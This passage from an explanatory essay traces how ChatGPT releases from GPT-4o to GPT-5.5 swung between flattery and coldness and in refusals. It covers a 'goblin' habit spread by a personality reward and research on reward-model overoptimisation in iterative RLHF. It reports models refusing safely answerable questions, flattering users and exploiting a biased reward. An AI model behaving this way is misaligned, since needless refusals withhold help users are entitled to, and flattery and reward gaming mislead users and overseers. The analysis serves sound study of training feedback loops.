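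In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is probably a less biased measure, but it takes longer to collect. A team that relies on it should make smaller corrections, or start fewer releases before the results arrive.

### From flattering to cold and back

For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the fast model's responses were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

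Within days, users were making the opposite complaint. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025), many found GPT-5's answers shorter and less engaging, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a warmer model. In mid-August, OpenAI added small touches such as "Good question". According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported "already a backlash" in its headline.

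OpenAI went further in the same direction on 12 November, when it announced GPT-5.1, a model that was "warmer by default" (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025). After the launch, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. GPT-5.2 Instant kept the warmer tone in December, according to the release note copied in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse for everyday work* (2025).

The corrections then reversed direction. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, acknowledges that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. The new model cut phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an update on 16 March reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and GPT-5.5 Instant, released on 5 May, asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and used fewer gratuitous emojis.

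If complaints are a fair guide, warmth went from too high to too low, back to too high, and then down again. A delayed correction could produce that pattern. However, the published sycophancy scores show only one large drop, measured from the latest GPT-4o rather than the version OpenAI had withdrawn. The August announcement also treats warmth and sycophancy as separate quantities, since warmth rose while sycophancy reportedly did not.

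Flattery and friendliness may still be linked in training. If the model that graded GPT-5's responses sometimes misclassified friendliness as flattery, penalising flattery would also have made GPT-5 less friendly. That would be the same kind of side effect as when a model learns to resist wrong suggestions and starts to reject right ones. This link is only a guess, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

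### Refusals that rose and fell

Refusals seem to have swung too. OpenAI switched to safe-completion training for GPT-5 partly because models trained to refuse outright were unreliable when a user's intent was unclear. It reported better safety and substantially more helpful answers overall. But on a difficult new test, GPT-5's fast model produced disallowed content more often than GPT-4o in two categories, sexual exploitation and threatening hate speech. Both differences were statistically significant, although OpenAI judged the sexual content to be low in severity. The company promised improvements in all categories, especially these two.

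On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the work involved more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%.

By early 2026, users were complaining that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy and refused questions it could safely answer, especially on sensitive topics. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it wouldn't do, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and worked out a range.

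In its accounts, OpenAI does not connect the safety work of 2025 with the needless refusals of GPT-5.2, so they don't establish that a single correction went too far, from too permissive in August to too cautious in winter. The company calls the later reduction in refusals significant but gives no rate, so readers cannot compare it with the earlier change. A refusal count might also miss the problem, since GPT-5.2 did eventually answer the archery question.

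### How the goblins spread

A habit can also grow over several releases without anyone intending it. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what the company learned after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

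At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did, on average. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

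Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it didn't. Reusing the model's outputs as examples in later training could spread the habit further, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. This feedback amplifies a behaviour instead of correcting it, because the more often one model mentions goblins, the more often they appear in the next model's training data.

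OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in the middle of March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins when they first tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions. This series of releases is a real example of the delay in the small model.

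Mentions of goblins and gremlins in real use rose, dropped in March, and rose again with GPT-5.5. The drop came from retiring a personality and the second rise from training that was already under way, so the pattern only resembles an oscillation.

### Rival explanations for the swings in warmth

A few reversals are very little evidence of overshoot. If each release were equally likely to strike users as too warm or too cold, regardless of what came before, verdicts on three consecutive releases would alternate a quarter of the time. Estimating a damping ratio would also require measuring the warmth of every release on the same scale, but OpenAI's announcements describe warmth only in words.

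The small model also assumes that each release starts from where the last one ended. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Such a system might be cold because it started out that way, even if nobody had over-corrected for flattery. Besides complaining about its tone, users said that GPT-5 was slower and allowed fewer prompts.

OpenAI's explanation is that people want different things. In April 2025, it wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* quotes Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, making the same point. Suppose half of users want a warmth of 3 on some scale and half want 7. A default of 7 annoys the first group, 3 annoys the second, and 5 partly annoys both. If the developers respond to whichever group complains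 most, they may keep moving the default back and forth.

Some users may object to change itself. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that people have become attached to ChatGPT's personality and have rebelled when it changed. Suppose warmth starts at 10 and a release cuts it by 4. Users protest, so the next release reverses half of the cut. Other users protest that change, and the developers reverse half of it too. If this pattern continues, warmth goes 10, 6, 8, 7, 7.5 and settles at about 7.3. There is no target in this example, although the sequence looks like a damped oscillation around one. The final level depends on the starting level, so if warmth had started at 9, it would have settled at about 6.3.

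The target may also have moved. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use needed great care. Even a model that followed its target perfectly would become warmer or cooler as the target changed.

OpenAI could test these explanations by running its saved models on one fixed set of prompts and asking the same people to rate all the responses. It would also need to know what its developers had measured when they chose each correction. If delay caused the swings, some corrections should have continued after warmth had reached the intended level. For now, new models and differing tastes explain the complaints at least as well as delay does.

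### When the reward model changes too

In the loop described so far, the developers change the model but not the sensor, which is the reward model. In iterative RLHF, they also retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest model's responses. Wolf and colleagues found that this reduced overoptimisation. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this retraining can go wrong.

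In a simplified case, the quality of an answer depends only on its warmth x and equals 10 − 2(x − 2)², so the best level is x = 2. The reward model cannot represent this curve because it can only multiply warmth by a weight w. When the language model reaches x = 2, retraining sets w to 5, which gives its answers their true score of 10. But because w is positive, the reward model still scores warmer answers higher, so the language model's answers keep getting warmer, past the best level.

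If a penalty of x²/16 discourages the model from going too far, it can settle at x = 4, where w is 0.5. Quality there is only 2, and the reward model's score is also 2. The reward model is accurate for the answers the model now gives but wrong about which direction would improve them, so checking it only on those answers would reveal no error.

The general argument concerns what the language model's training leaves out. Today's responses become tomorrow's training data for the reward model, so each response has two effects on future reward:

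effective reward = current score + effect of this response on future scores

Gauthier and colleagues derive the second term from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how one extra example would change a trained model. Standard training ignores this term. In their analysis, a model that took it into account would behave better rather than manipulate its reward model, because overrated answers would lose their high scores at the next retraining.

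They call the failure of standard training alignment collapse and reproduced it in a simulation where the model produced lists of ten numbers and the true quality of each list was known. Quality improved at first, but the model then drifted away from the best output. Using a much larger reward model largely prevented this, as did keeping all past data. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. The benefit of keeping all past data fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling data helps.

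Gauthier and colleagues point out that the model's true quality did not oscillate, although its path appears to in a two-dimensional plot. The problem is again a biased sensor, and retraining on a narrow set of recent outputs can preserve the bias.

The remedy lowers an answer's score by an amount that depends on how much the reward model overrates it. In the warmth example, at x = 4, a slightly warmer answer would be overrated and a slightly cooler one underrated, so the correction pushes the model back towards 2. Because true quality is unknown in practice, a second version uses the change in the reward model's scores after its latest update, on the assumption that an answer whose score has just dropped was probably overrated.

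They tried both versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, then had another model compare its answers to 817 questions with those from standard training. The version that used true preferences won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties, but it chose responses using information that the standard method lacked. The practical version, which allows a fairer comparison, won 242, lost 201 and tied the rest, a small advantage from a single training run.

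Repeated training really can oscillate when preferences form a cycle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds of IPO with three responses, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each preference has a majority of 50% plus a. Giving all three responses equal probability is a resting point, but the model will circle it indefinitely if

α² + a²g²/3 > 1

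The parameter α measures how closely the reference model follows the latest model, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a complete replacement each round. The parameter g is the strength of each update multiplied by the share of sampled responses that come from the latest model. With majorities of 80%, the oscillation persists once g exceeds 2.5 if α is 0.9, or 5 if α is 0.5. If α is 1, the oscillation persists however small the updates are.

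Chen and colleagues also ran their equations on preferences derived from human ratings of real responses. Stronger updates and a less fixed reference increased the oscillation in 118 cases with cycles. In 4,924 cases with a consistent order, the same changes concentrated nearly all the probability on the top response. The cycles are partly artificial because the researchers randomly chose which quality to compare each pair on. They also applied the equations to four responses at a time and did not train a language model. Still, the result shows that preferences alone can make successive releases cycle, even if every measurement is accurate and up to date.

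### Making the loop steadier

Smaller corrections help with both delay and cycles. So does a fixed reference model, which stops each round from building entirely on the last.

Faster measurement allows larger corrections. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an extra phase in which volunteers would test some models before launch. A team can also correct a model faster by changing its system prompt than by retraining it. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt overnight, though it notes that prompts have a more limited effect than training. If the new prompt stays in place, the next model can overshoot. Suppose the prompt removes half of an error, and the next model's training removes all of the error measured before the prompt changed. Together, they overcorrect by half the original error.

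If people want different levels, no correction to a shared default will satisfy them all. GPT-5.1 added more preset tones, and OpenAI began an experiment that let some users set how warm and concise ChatGPT was and how often it used emojis. Altman had called such customisation "the real solution" in August. Users can then correct the tone during a conversation instead of waiting for the next release. But some may choose more flattery than is good for them, and OpenAI offers such control only where it believes doing so is safe. Training for one setting can also change the others, as happened with the Nerdy personality.

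OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour, including personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. That rule might have stopped the April update. A cold model would pass a test for sycophancy alone, so a launch test needs a minimum for warmth as well as a maximum for flattery. Launch tests also catch only the faults that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI notes that no failing evaluation pointed to the goblins, which the company first counted because a safety researcher had come across a few. An automatic list of words that had become much more common since the previous release would probably have included "goblin".
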